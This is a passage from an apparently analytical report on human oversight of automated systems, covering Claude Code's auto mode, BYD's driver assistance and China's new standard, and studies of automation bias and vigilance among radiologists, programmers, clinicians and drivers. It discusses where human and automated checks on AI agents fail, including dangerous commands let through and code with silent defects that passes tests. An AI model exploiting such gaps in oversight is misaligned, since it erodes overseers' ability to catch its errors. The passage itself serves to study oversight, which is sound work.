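Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI tools, accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't make them safe, and thinks auto mode is the better option. But he points out that it would still have let 11 per cent of the dangerous commands through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. He prefers to run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could do real damage. Tencent takes the same approach by restricting WorkBuddy to chosen folders. Limiting an agent's access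 in this way makes it matter less who reviews its actions.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most Claude apps on the same plans. Its safety figures come only from Claude Code, so they are weak evidence about users of the other apps, many of whom are presumably not programmers. If these users are worse than programmers at judging what an agent is about to do, the case for an automated check is stronger. But they may also ask for different actions, such as sending an email to a client, and auto mode may not catch 89 per cent of the mistakes there.

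Companies on Enterprise plans had more say than individual subscribers. Auto mode stayed optional for them at first so that administrators could review the change, and Anthropic promised to email them before changing the default. An administrator can also decide for everyone, as at Garner Health, an Anthropic customer, where a company-wide setting gave all 550 employees auto mode. When an employer sets the default, employees still haven't chosen it themselves, but at least someone at the company has looked at it.

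The change will also make later figures on human reviewers harder to interpret. The people who still approve each action by hand are increasingly those who chose to, and they probably care more about reviewing than the average user did before the change. Their catch rate could be far above 13.6 per cent even if no reviewer has improved.

### Driver assistance as standard equipment

A default in a car can add overseers on a much larger scale. On 10 February 2025 the Chinese carmaker BYD announced that it was putting its driver assistance system, God's Eye, into its whole range. The system would be standard on models above 100,000 yuan (about €13,300) and available on most, but not all, of the cheaper ones, according to Gasgoo's *BYD to equip entire vehicle lineup with ‘God’s Eye’* (2025). Lim (2025), in *BYD expands ‘God’s Eye’ intelligent driving into its entry level cars*, puts the number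 of models at over 20, including the Seagull at under $10,000.

Buyers paid nothing extra for God's Eye, BYD's driver aid. Even in the cheapest cars, it can follow a route on a motorway, overtaking and taking exits by itself (newmobility.news, *BYD to equip all its cars with ‘God’s Eye’ advanced driver aid*, 2025). BYD reserved the version for city streets for more expensive models. The least committed buyers therefore have less to supervise, since a motorway has no traffic lights or pedestrians, but they travel at higher speeds and go for longer stretches in which nothing happens.

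Somebody who buys a Seagull may just want a cheap car, not the driver assistance that comes as standard. But that default is weaker than Claude Code's old one, which gave new users the prompts from the start. A Seagull driver still has to switch the assistance on, so an owner who distrusts it can leave it off.

BYD had sold more than 4.19 million cars with driver assistance by November 2026, including 245,500 in October, according to 每日经济新闻's *比亚迪辅助驾驶车型保有量超419万辆* (2026). Not all of them have God's Eye, because BYD's count includes cars with a system made by Huawei, as 凤凰网科技's *比亚迪辅助驾驶车型保有量超372万辆* (2026) notes. In August 2026, according to the same article, 201,533 of the 440,293 vehicles BYD sold had driver assistance. That is less than half, which seems low for a standard feature. Exports probably explain most of the gap, since BYD sold 188,746 vehicles abroad that month, according to 黄's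 *比亚迪：天神之眼辅助驾驶车型保有量破372万辆* (2026). If all the cars with driver assistance went to Chinese buyers, about four in five of BYD's sales in China had it.

BYD's figures on cars and kilometres don't show whether a few enthusiasts do most of the supervising or millions of people each do a little. The company reports that God's Eye generates data from more than 260 million kilometres a day, or about 62 kilometres for each of 4.19 million cars. That looks more like the cars' total driving than the distance driven with the assistance switched on.

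黄 reports that BYD promised in July 2025 to cover losses from automated parking in every car with God's Eye, and that in May 2026 it added a year of cover for city driving in cars with the two more advanced versions. This could reflect confidence in the software. It could also weaken a driver's financial reason to pay attention, although the risk of injury is surely the stronger reason.

Other carmakers followed BYD. Reuters' *China bans 'smart' and 'autonomous' driving terms from vehicle ads* (2025) names Leapmotor and Toyota among those that put similar features into affordable cars. According to Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026), 70 per cent of new passenger cars in China had this kind of assistance by the first half of 2026, and more than 30 per cent had a system that can follow a navigation route. Most people who buy a new car in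 China now get a system they have to oversee.

### The Chinese rules

Work on a mandatory national standard for driver assistance began in January 2024, more than a year before BYD's announcement, according to 全国汽车标准化技术委员会's *《智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求》（征求意见稿）编制说明* (2025), the explanatory note to the draft. The regulation therefore doesn't seem to have been simply a reaction to BYD putting driver assistance into millions of cheap cars. The industry ministry and the market regulator also issued a joint notice on driver assistance on 25 February 2025, according to CMS's *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission*. That was 15 days after the BYD event, which is hardly enough time to write such a notice from scratch.

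Tougher measures came in April, after a crash that did not involve BYD. According to ETSC's *China bans public beta testing of automated driving systems* (2025), a Xiaomi SU7 crashed at high speed on 29 March, killing three people. It had been in an assisted driving mode just before the collision. On 16 April the ministry met nearly 60 representatives of the car industry. Reuters, which saw a transcript, reports that the ministry banned the terms "smart driving" and "autonomous driving" from advertisements for driver assistance. Carmakers also had to test software updates properly and get approval before sending them to customers' cars. BYD's move was still part of the background. Xiao's *Chinese Regulator Forbids Carmakers From Overhyping Smart Driving Features* (2025) presents the ministry's announcement in the context of these systems spreading to mainstream models.

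Much of the response concerned what drivers know. The technical guide attached to the February notice, *智能网联汽车产品准入、召回及软件在线升级管理与技术指南*, requires carmakers to explain the driver's responsibilities and the system's limits in terms ordinary users can understand, in the manual, on the car's screen and on their website. It also bars them from giving a system a name that suggests the car drives itself. These rules are sensible for people who never chose the feature and haven't read about it, but they address only a lack of training and do nothing about a loss of vigilance.

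全国汽车标准化技术委员会 explains that the growing number of equipped cars, together with weak systems and misuse by drivers, had led to a series of accidents. The draft national standard, published in September 2025, therefore went further and combined training with monitoring and a temporary ban for drivers who repeatedly stopped paying attention. The ban would last at least 30 minutes, according to *China Opens Draft Safety Standards for L2 Driver Assistance to Public Consultation* (Ge, 2025).

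The explanation is consistent with the idea that widening the user base lowers the catch rate, but it contains no figures that would test that idea. If twice as many cars had driver assistance, we would expect about twice as many accidents involving it, even if the new drivers were just as careful as the old ones.

The draft's warning times show how much inattention it would allow. In a car that can follow a navigation route, a driver who looks away must get a first warning within 5 seconds, a stronger one within another 3 and an order to take control within another 5. If the driver still does nothing, the car must begin to stop within 10 more seconds. The total is 23 seconds, during which a car at 120 kilometres an hour covers about 770 metres. Manufacturers may warn drivers sooner. The limits apply only above 10 kilometres an hour, so someone looking at a phone at a red light need not get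 any warning until the car is moving.

Like Anthropic, the committee combined human oversight with an automated safeguard. Its draft required automatic emergency braking in every car with this kind of assistance. But emergency braking deals mainly with imminent collisions, whereas auto mode reviews an action before it happens, so the driver has to catch more problems than the Claude Code user does.

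The final standard takes effect on 1 January 2027. Users will have to read the instructions and complete training before using the system, according to 太原新闻网's *组合驾驶辅助系统有了明确安全规范* (2026), which reprints a People's Daily article. They will also have to confirm periodically that they have read and understood the instructions. Ge reported that the draft called for a check of the driver's training each time the car was started, so the final rule may be looser.

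The standard's training requirement is an access condition, meaning something a person must satisfy before using a system. BYD dropped the price that used to determine who got driver assistance, and the standard requires training instead. Training could well be the better filter, provided drivers do more than tap through some screens.

The standard will take a while to reach many drivers. The version submitted for approval in April 2026 gave newly approved models 13 months to comply after the standard takes effect, and models already on sale 25 months, according to Gasgoo's *Draft for Approval of Mandatory National Standard*. If the final text keeps those periods, the deadlines fall in early 2028 and early 2029. Because the standard governs the approval of car models, it presumably doesn't require anyone to train the owners of the 4.19 million cars BYD has already sold.

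## Do less trained people catch fewer of the machine's errors?

China's new standard will require drivers to complete training before they use driver assistance, presumably because the committee behind it expects trained people to supervise better. GAO's audit and Anthropic's 1,053-person test don't show whether they do, but several other studies compare more and less skilled overseers, mostly doctors and programmers.

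"Trained" can mean different things. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) distinguishes between users' knowledge of their subject, data analysis and AI. Ziadeh and Knoche found that studies disagree on whether experts in a subject defer too much to AI, even when the systems are similarly automated. They suspect that researchers often describe tasks and users too vaguely for anyone to work out why the findings differ.

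People who oversee a machine can differ in task knowledge, tool experience and knowledge of the tool's failures. Task knowledge is the ability to do the job without the machine, such as driving the car or reading the mammogram. Tool experience is time spent using the machine. Knowledge of its failures means knowing what it tends to get wrong and what those mistakes look like. A driving instructor who has never sat in a Tesla has task knowledge but no tool experience. An owner who has driven 20,000 miles with FSD may still not know that it can pull away at a red light, if they have never seen it happen.

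### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast-imaging findings. A purported AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its suggestions were correct for the first 10, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but wrong for 12 of the other 40.

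| Experience | Radiologists | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On average, the inexperienced radiologists correctly classified between two and three of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, and the very experienced ones between five and six. The inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which in practice could send a healthy woman for more tests.

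The very experienced radiologists had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, which published the study. There were only five of them, but their lead over the inexperienced group is large compared with the spread within each group, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The moderately experienced group did barely better than the inexperienced one. Even the very experienced group got more than half of these mammograms wrong, which fits the older finding that experts are prone to automation bias too.

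When the suggestions were right, the three groups scored within three percentage points of each other. A hospital with a fairly accurate system would therefore see little difference between its newest and most senior radiologists until the system made a mistake.

The 79.7 and 19.8 per cent figures come from different mammograms, so the drop between them does not measure the damage done by wrong advice. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers acknowledged they did not compare these results with those of radiologists reading without AI. An inexperienced radiologist without AI would probably have scored somewhere in between. The share of errors noticed may also have been higher than 19.8 per cent, because a radiologist could notice that a suggestion was wrong and then choose another wrong category.

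*Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, cautions that the figures don't apply directly to practice, because the radiologists were responding to a simulated system. The system's suggestions were also wrong for 30 per cent of the later mammograms. If a real product makes far fewer mistakes, its users have less reason to become suspicious.

A smaller experiment includes the missing comparison. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined 20 scans of the brain's blood vessels, both with and without AI. In some of the scans, the software marked a harmless variation as a possible aneurysm. Without AI, inexperienced and very experienced readers both rated 63 per cent of these scans as unremarkable. When readers saw the false alarms, the share fell to 23 per cent for inexperienced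 readers and from 60 to 47 per cent for moderately experienced readers, but did not change for very experienced readers.

This suggests that the inexperienced readers could do the task about as well as the experts but were less willing to stick to their own judgement when the software disagreed. If so, testing how well people read scans on their own would not have identified the weaker overseers. But each group's figures come from 30 readings, apparently by three people, so one unusually deferential reader could account for much of the drop.

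Readers may not need 15 years of experience to become more resistant to the AI's errors. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) describes a simulation with radiology residents, who are doctors still in specialist training. Misleading AI output nearly halved early-stage residents' accuracy on cancers. Advanced residents, who had completed a dedicated placement in breast imaging, did about as well with misleading output as with correct output. However, even when the AI was right, the early-stage residents chose the right BI-RADS category for only 44 per cent of cancers, so some of their trouble was that they couldn't yet do the classification.

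Pathologists show a similar pattern. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI model's estimates. Their average reliance on the AI was 0.51, on a scale from 0 (ignoring its estimate) to 1 (adopting it). In the researchers' statistical model, people with more than 15 years of experience scored roughly 0.18 lower than people with less than five, but only two participants had less than five years of experience.

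Relying less on AI doesn't necessarily mean overseeing it better, because somebody who ignores all of its advice misses the good advice too. In this experiment, wrong estimates from the model led experts to abandon a correct judgement 38 times, or in about 7 per cent of assessments, while correct estimates led them to fix a mistake 29 times. Pathologists who ignored the model would have avoided the 38 errors but left the 29 mistakes uncorrected.

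### Programmers and silent defects

Unlike an image reader, who can at least see what the software is claiming, a programmer often gets finished code with no sign that anything is wrong. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct for two tasks and failed the automatic checks for two others. For the remaining two, the code had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the checks but did not do everything the task required.

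In one task, for example, the agent had to add up a customer's charges and subtract any refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this error, but a participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see that the balance was not zero.

The six participants who rated themselves as beginners in Python fixed 16.7 per cent of the silent defects, the 23 intermediate programmers fixed 39.1 per cent and the seven advanced ones 57.1 per cent. Each person had two silent defects to fix, so the beginners fixed roughly two out of 12 and the advanced group eight out of 14. If one beginner who missed both defects had fixed both, the beginners' rate would have doubled. The overall rank correlation between skill and success is only just statistically significant (0.34, p = 0.041), so these percentages are at best a rough guide to the size of the gap.

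The researchers recruited only people who knew basic Python, so even the beginners could read and write simple scripts. Someone who can't read code at all might do even worse. The beginners' confidence also wasn't lower in proportion to their worse performance. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 79 per cent of the silent defects they missed, so many of them would have seen no reason to ask for help.

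Dissanayake and colleagues also traced where the checking went wrong. They had usable results for 71 attempts at tasks with a silent defect. In 65 of these, the participant did at least one check beyond the compulsory one. But in 23 attempts the checking was only generic, such as rerunning an old example or asking the agent to look over its own code. In 35, the participant produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, but in five of those they looked at it without realising what it meant. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 attempts.

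Most people who missed a defect had therefore made some effort to check, but either didn't know what to look for or didn't understand what they saw. This suggests they lacked knowledge more than vigilance, though vigilance probably played some part. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they spotted the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although some of the extra time must have gone on repairs. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and so didn't seem worth much effort.

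### What success rates leave out

A much larger dataset seems to show that a programming background hardly matters. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each transcript, inferred the user's occupation where it could, and rated the user's expertise in the task at hand on a five-point scale. A senior engineer asking a first question about the Rust language is therefore rated a beginner, while an accountant who has never used Python can be rated an expert if they know exactly which accounting rules a script has to enforce.

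Anthropic called a session a verified success if the model rated the user's goal as achieved and there was firm evidence for it, such as passing tests, saved code changes or the user's confirmation. Novices reached this standard in 15 per cent of sessions, and everyone from intermediate upwards in 28 to 33 per cent. These figures are adjusted for the type and value of the work, among other things. When sessions ran into trouble, novices reached verified success in 4 per cent of them and experts in 15 per cent. Novices gave up without writing any code in 19 per cent of these sessions, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for everyone else.

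The gap between occupations was much smaller. Among sessions that produced code, 34 per cent of those by people in software jobs ended in verified success, compared with 29 per cent of those by people in other jobs. Managers did slightly better than software engineers, perhaps because they more often tell Claude when they have got what they wanted. The fastest-growing groups of users outside software were in management, sales and law. If the success rates were a good measure of oversight, the arrival of these users would be little cause for concern.

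But a session can succeed by this measure while containing an error that nobody caught. Every silent defect in the Python experiment passed the automatic checks, and the participants who missed one were usually satisfied with the result. Anthropic's method could easily have counted such a session as a verified success. If lawyers miss many more silent defects than engineers do, the five-point gap might not show it. The measure may also count a session as a failure when the user oversaw the agent well, by spotting a serious problem and abandoning the work.

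Another problem is that the expertise rating depends partly on what users ask Claude to verify, and on whether the user tends to correct Claude or Claude the user. Someone who catches Claude's mistakes will therefore look more expert. The higher success rate of experts may partly mean that people who check well get better results, which doesn't show that people who already have more training will check better.

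Experts also give themselves more to check. A typical instruction from an expert led to 12 actions and about 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice. An expert could therefore catch a larger share of the errors and still miss more errors per instruction.

### Having used AI before

If new users mainly lack practice with the tool, they should catch up within weeks or months. But the evidence that practice helps is fairly weak. In the Python experiment, people who said they often used AI agents fixed no more silent defects than people who didn't, although 36 participants are too few to rule out a moderate benefit.

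In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 259 US clinicians to choose treatments for hospital patients who were struggling to breathe. The patients could have pneumonia, heart failure, a chronic lung disease or any combination of these. Each clinician handled three written cases alone and then six with an AI model. When the model was wrong and the clinicians saw its predictions, 50 per cent of their treatment decisions were correct, compared with 62 per cent when they worked alone.

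Accuracy fell by 12 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool in their practice, and by 9 points among those who had. The difference between the groups was small, but it was much larger in a second version of the experiment, in which clinicians saw a message that the model "defers to you" instead of its wrong predictions. Compared with when they worked alone, clinicians new to such tools then failed to give a needed treatment 13 percentage points more often, and experienced users 2 points more often.

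The newcomers may have taken a missing prediction for a disease as a sign that the patient didn't have it. Yet before starting, every clinician in this version had to tick a statement that the model might or might not have identified the disease in such cases. Confirming the explanation evidently did not guarantee that people acted on it. Experienced users may have learned from practice what a missing prediction means.

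Age or profession could also explain the result, because the 78 clinicians with AI experience were older than the 181 without it and more likely to be physicians. Jabbour and colleagues present the comparison as exploratory and did not test it for statistical significance because the study was too small.

Anthropic (2026) reports that people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier were about four percentage points more likely than newer users to have a successful conversation, after adjustments for task, country and choice of model. But people who find Claude useless tend to leave, so those who remain after six months would do better than average even if nobody had learned anything. Anthropic also used Claude to judge whether each conversation had succeeded, so an error that both Claude and the user missed would not lower the measured success rate.

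In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) analysed how 140 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI. Neither years of experience, nor specialising in chest imaging, nor having used AI tools before reliably predicted how much the AI would help or harm a radiologist's performance. The size of the AI's errors mattered more.

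This is evidence against a simple link between skill and good use of AI, but it doesn't show who catches more of the AI's errors, because Yu and colleagues measured the combined effect of good and bad advice. A less skilled radiologist might gain more when the AI is right and lose more when it is wrong, and the gains and losses could cancel out. All the participants also received training on the system and saw examples of its predictions, which would have reduced any advantage from earlier experience.

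### When the best readers lose the most

An older study suggests that a tool's mistakes can most harm the performance of the most skilled people. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed a trial in which 50 professionals each read 180 mammograms, 60 of them showing cancer, once alone and once with software that marked suspicious areas. The original trial had found no significant difference between reading with and without the software.

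Povyakalo and colleagues scored each reader by the share of cancers they flagged without the software, minus the share of healthy women they flagged. Someone who flagged 80 per cent of the cancers and 20 per cent of the healthy women would score 0.6. They compared the six readers who scored at least 0.65 with the other 44. They classed the 15 cancers that at least half of the readers had missed as difficult, and the other 45 as easy.

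The software helped the 44 weaker readers find 1.6 percentage points more of the easy cancers, or less than one extra cancer in 45. But with it, the six best readers found 14.5 points fewer of the difficult ones, or about two fewer in 15. Without the software, the best readers had found 40 per cent of the difficult cancers and the others 29 per cent. A drop of 14.5 points would take the best readers to about 26 per cent, which is lower than the others' score without the software.

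A likely explanation is that the software had correctly marked only four of the 15 difficult cancers, and readers may treat an unmarked area as cleared. This would be an error of omission, like the clinicians' failure to treat conditions on which the AI model gave no opinion. In two follow-up studies by the same researchers, which included many cancers that the software had failed to mark, radiologists also found fewer cancers when they used it. But when Povyakalo and colleagues analysed correctly marked cancers separately from the rest, they found no significant effect on the best readers for either set of cancers, so the explanation remains unconfirmed.

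There is also a statistical reason to doubt the result. Some of the six top scorers had probably been lucky in their readings without the software, and would have done worse the second time with or without it. Likewise, some of the weaker readers would have improved anyway. Yu and colleagues found that AI seemed to help weaker radiologists more when they used the same X-rays to measure both a radiologist's skill and the effect of AI, but the relationship was no longer significant when they used separate sets of X-rays.

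Povyakalo and colleagues considered this problem and thought it minor, because a reader's score was only weakly related to the share of cancers they found without the software. But they chose the 0.65 cut-off after seeing where the harm appeared, which tends to exaggerate a difference. The trial would be more convincing if they had picked the best readers using one set of mammograms and tested them on another.

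Even if the effect is real, it would show only that skilled readers can lose an advantage they had when working alone, not that weaker readers catch more of the software's errors. This conflicts with the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which the most experienced radiologists coped best with wrong suggestions. The type of error may explain the difference. An expert who sees a wrong BI-RADS category can dispute it, but a missing mark leaves nothing to dispute. However, skilled programmers still seemed to find more of the coding agent's silent defects, which also came with no warning.

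Less trained people can also gain more from a tool overall, even if they are worse at catching its errors. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (2025), a study from Singapore, AI raised the share of cancers found by junior residents from 56.9 to 61.6 per cent, and by senior residents from 55.4 to 64.1 per cent. The share found by consultants, the most senior group, rose from 68.5 to 70.5 per cent, which could be due to chance. A hospital might reasonably give the software to its residents first. But residents with AI still found fewer cancers than consultants did without it, so the software did not make up for the difference in training.

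### Which kind of knowledge matters

The evidence is strongest that knowledge of the task helps people catch the machine's errors. Jabbour and colleagues split the same clinicians by profession and by whether they were new to AI tools, which allows a rough comparison. Wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 18 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who have less medical training, and by 10 points among physicians. That 8-point gap is larger than the 3-point gap between clinicians who were new to AI tools and those who were not. In the Python experiment, catching defects was also related to programming skill but not to experience with agents. Each comparison is shaky on its own, but both suggest that task knowledge matters more than experience with AI.

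Using a tool may teach people little about its failures because they discover so few of them. A programmer who accepts a defect they don't notice thinks the agent got it right, and after a hundred such tasks may trust the agent more without being any better at checking its work. Experience with a tool should help mainly where users discover its mistakes soon afterwards.

The Python experiment offers some evidence for this. Halfway through, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had actually performed. Participants fixed 28 per cent of the silent defects before this feedback and 51 per cent afterwards. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but more likely to recognise a defect. One participant who had failed a task said it "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". Practice with the interface could explain some of the improvement, and knowing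 that an experiment contains traps is different from knowing how an agent fails in real work.

The benefit of seeing a failure may also be short-lived. When a silent defect came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 attempts. When the agent did one task correctly in between, they fixed it in only one of 11. Those 11 attempts came from six people, so this is at most a hint that a failure can make people briefly suspicious without teaching them much that lasts.

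If task knowledge matters most, the effect of widening access depends on whether the old barrier kept out people who lacked it. Tesla's $12,000 price did not select for good drivers, so a free trial may do little to lower users' knowledge of driving, though newcomers will know less about how the software fails. OpenClaw's complicated set-up kept out many people who couldn't have judged what the agent was doing with their files and passwords, and Tencent's helpers removed that barrier in under half an hour.

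People from other professions who use a coding agent are harder to classify as trained or untrained, because they may know one part of the task very well and another part not at all. An accountant can see that a script has got the month-end figures wrong. But to answer a permission prompt, the accountant has to judge the command the agent wants to run, and knowing accounting doesn't help them recognise a command that would delete the accounts.

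## Do overseers become more or less vigilant with experience?

New users usually know less about a machine, but they may watch it at least as closely as experienced users do. If vigilance falls with experience, adding many new users could make the average overseer more vigilant, at least for a while.

### Why attention falls when errors are rare

People get worse at watching the longer they do it without a break, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. In the classic experiments, people watching for brief, occasional signals miss more of them as the session goes on. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment also refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session. But this decline happens over minutes or hours, and a driver presumably starts fresh the next morning, so it doesn't explain a difference between beginners and people who have used a system for months.

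The rarity of errors also matters. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures of jumbled objects. When half the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools. When only one picture in a hundred contained a tool, they missed 30 per cent.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combines 29 publications on this effect. It uses signal detection theory, which uses two numbers to describe a searcher. Sensitivity (d′) is how well the person can tell a target from everything else, and the criterion (c) is how much evidence the person needs before reporting a target. In the standard model, the share of targets found is Φ(d′/2 − c) and the false-alarm rate is Φ(−d′/2 − c), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

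Suppose d′ is 2.5 and c is 0. The searcher finds 89 per cent of targets and raises a false alarm on 11 per cent of empty pictures. If c rises to 0.75, the searcher finds 69 per cent of targets and raises a false alarm on 2 per cent of empty pictures. Misses nearly triple, although the searcher can distinguish targets from empty pictures as well as before.

Caruso and colleagues report roughly this pattern. When targets became rare, the criterion rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift, while sensitivity barely changed. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported the biggest effects, which can mean that weaker results went unpublished.

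Professional searchers, such as radiologists and airport screeners, did not differ significantly from novices in how much their decision criterion shifted when targets were rare. Training may help people recognise an error, as it seemed to for radiologists and programmers, but it may not stop them from missing more errors when errors are rare.

The effect was larger when people learned after every picture whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Drivers get similar feedback whenever the car handles a junction correctly. But in the Python experiment feedback seemed to help, probably because participants learned from it that the agent's mistakes were common.

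*Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into an urban hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Cancer is rare in such screening, and the radiologists missed 30 per cent of the added cancers. When six radiologists read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12 per cent. Rarity may not account for the whole gap, since people may also try harder when they know they are being studied.

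People can be good at finding common errors and bad at finding rare ones in the same task. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. Part of this gap may be because players were less familiar with the rarest items. Still, a driver who reliably corrects the software when it hesitates, as it routinely does, could easily miss the one time it pulls away at a red light.

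Some misses happen because people respond too quickly. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), people responded faster when targets were rare, and they could often correct a miss if given the chance. A programmer who clicks "approve" too quickly might likewise notice the mistake a second later, which helps if the action can be undone.

These experiments are more like answering a permission prompt than like driving. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a screening image stays in view until the examiner moves on, whereas the signals in vigilance experiments are brief. A permission prompt also waits for an answer, unlike a car that starts to move at a red light.

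Complacency adds to these effects, because a long run of success seems to show that checking is unnecessary. Such a run is usually weaker evidence than people think. A driver who has covered 300 miles without a dangerous mistake by the software can conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, only that it makes fewer than one such mistake per 100 miles. A rate just below that would still be terrible, but 300 uneventful miles probably feel like plenty of evidence.

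### Drivers in their first month

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent people in the Boston area a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car had Pilot Assist, a partial automation system that controls speed, following distance and lane position. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) reports on 29 drivers, 22 of whom had never driven a car with adaptive cruise control, which controls only speed and following distance. Everyone got about 90 minutes of one-to-one training, far more than Tesla's trial users got.

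Cameras recorded how often the drivers did something distracting with their hands and eyes, such as using a phone, adjusting the car's controls, eating or grooming. Volvo updated the software twice during the project, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups. Group A drove before both updates, group B between them and group C after both. The table gives the share of motorway driving time the drivers spent distracted.

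| Group | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Driving manually, weeks 1–2 | Driving manually, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 5.7% | 18.8% | 12.1% | 16.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 7.4% | 24.7% | 12.8% | 9.6% |
| C (9 drivers) | 31.8% | 33.7% | 15.2% | 18.7% |

Groups A and B fit the idea that beginners are cautious. In the first two weeks, they were distracted less often with Pilot Assist than when driving manually. In the last two weeks, they were distracted with Pilot Assist more than three times as often as in the first two, and more often than when driving manually.

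But these figures come from very little driving. In the analysed footage, group A's ten drivers used Pilot Assist for a combined 1.6 hours in the first half and 1.0 hour in the second. Group B's drivers used it for 2.4 hours in the first half and 0.6 hours in the second, and the latter is less than four minutes per driver. With so little footage, one driver eating a long meal at the wheel could noticeably change the result. The rise in distraction was statistically significant in group B but not quite in group A.

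Another figure from this project is less dramatic than it sounds. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), in a correction to its original figures, states that the first ten drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month as at the start. In the later analysis of group A, however, 17 is the ratio of the odds with Pilot Assist to the odds when driving manually, both in the last two weeks. The odds with Pilot Assist rose about tenfold from the first half to the second, as the share of time drivers had both hands off the wheel rose from 0.5 per cent to 6.2 per cent, or roughly four minutes of footage. Group B almost never let go of the wheel.

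Group C is the main evidence against the idea that beginners are cautious. Its drivers used Pilot Assist much more, for 18 hours in the first half, and were distracted for nearly a third of that time. Their distraction didn't increase much, because it was already so high at the start.

The study can't show why group C was different, because three things changed at once. The updated software kept steering in more places, which may have made it seem more trustworthy. The researchers had also recruited these drivers partly for how much they drove on motorways. In training, groups A and B heard mostly about where the system works and what it can't do, whereas group C heard about its benefits and watched a researcher demonstrate it. If the training made the difference, a company could make new users complacent before they start driving. Tesla's trial drivers, who probably saw more advertising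 than instructions, may have been more like group C.

In a second IIHS and MIT study, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot for a month. The car showed a reminder when it didn't detect hands on the wheel, and escalated its warnings if the driver still didn't respond. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that escalations per 1,000 miles fell by 64 per cent between the first week and the fourth. That drop alone doesn't show that the drivers had become more attentive.

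The first reminders became 26 per cent more frequent. Drivers learned how long they had to respond, nudged the wheel and went back to what they were doing. In the seconds around a reminder, they looked away from the road and did other things more often than they had at first. They had learned to respond to the reminders without becoming more vigilant. The reminders are an imperfect measure of attention, since about half of them appeared when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel.

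Other studies suggest that attention doesn't always fall. *A multi-method approach to understanding drivers' experiences and behavior* describes research with five partially automated cars in which inexperienced drivers initially paid more attention to their surroundings with the automation on than when driving manually. In related work discussed by Reagan and colleagues, McDonnell and colleagues retested drivers on the same roads after six weeks with such a car. The drivers' mental workload with the automation on had fallen on a simple motorway but not on a more complex one, and was still higher than when they drove manually. This suggests that people may relax mainly where the driving is easy, although workload is not the same as vigilance.

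### Claude Code users after hundreds of sessions

The best evidence on software agents comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), published when Claude Code still asked for approval by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while people who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent.

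Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. People with around 10 sessions interrupted 5 per cent of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9 per cent. A turn is the stretch of work from when Claude starts to when it stops, usually about 45 seconds.

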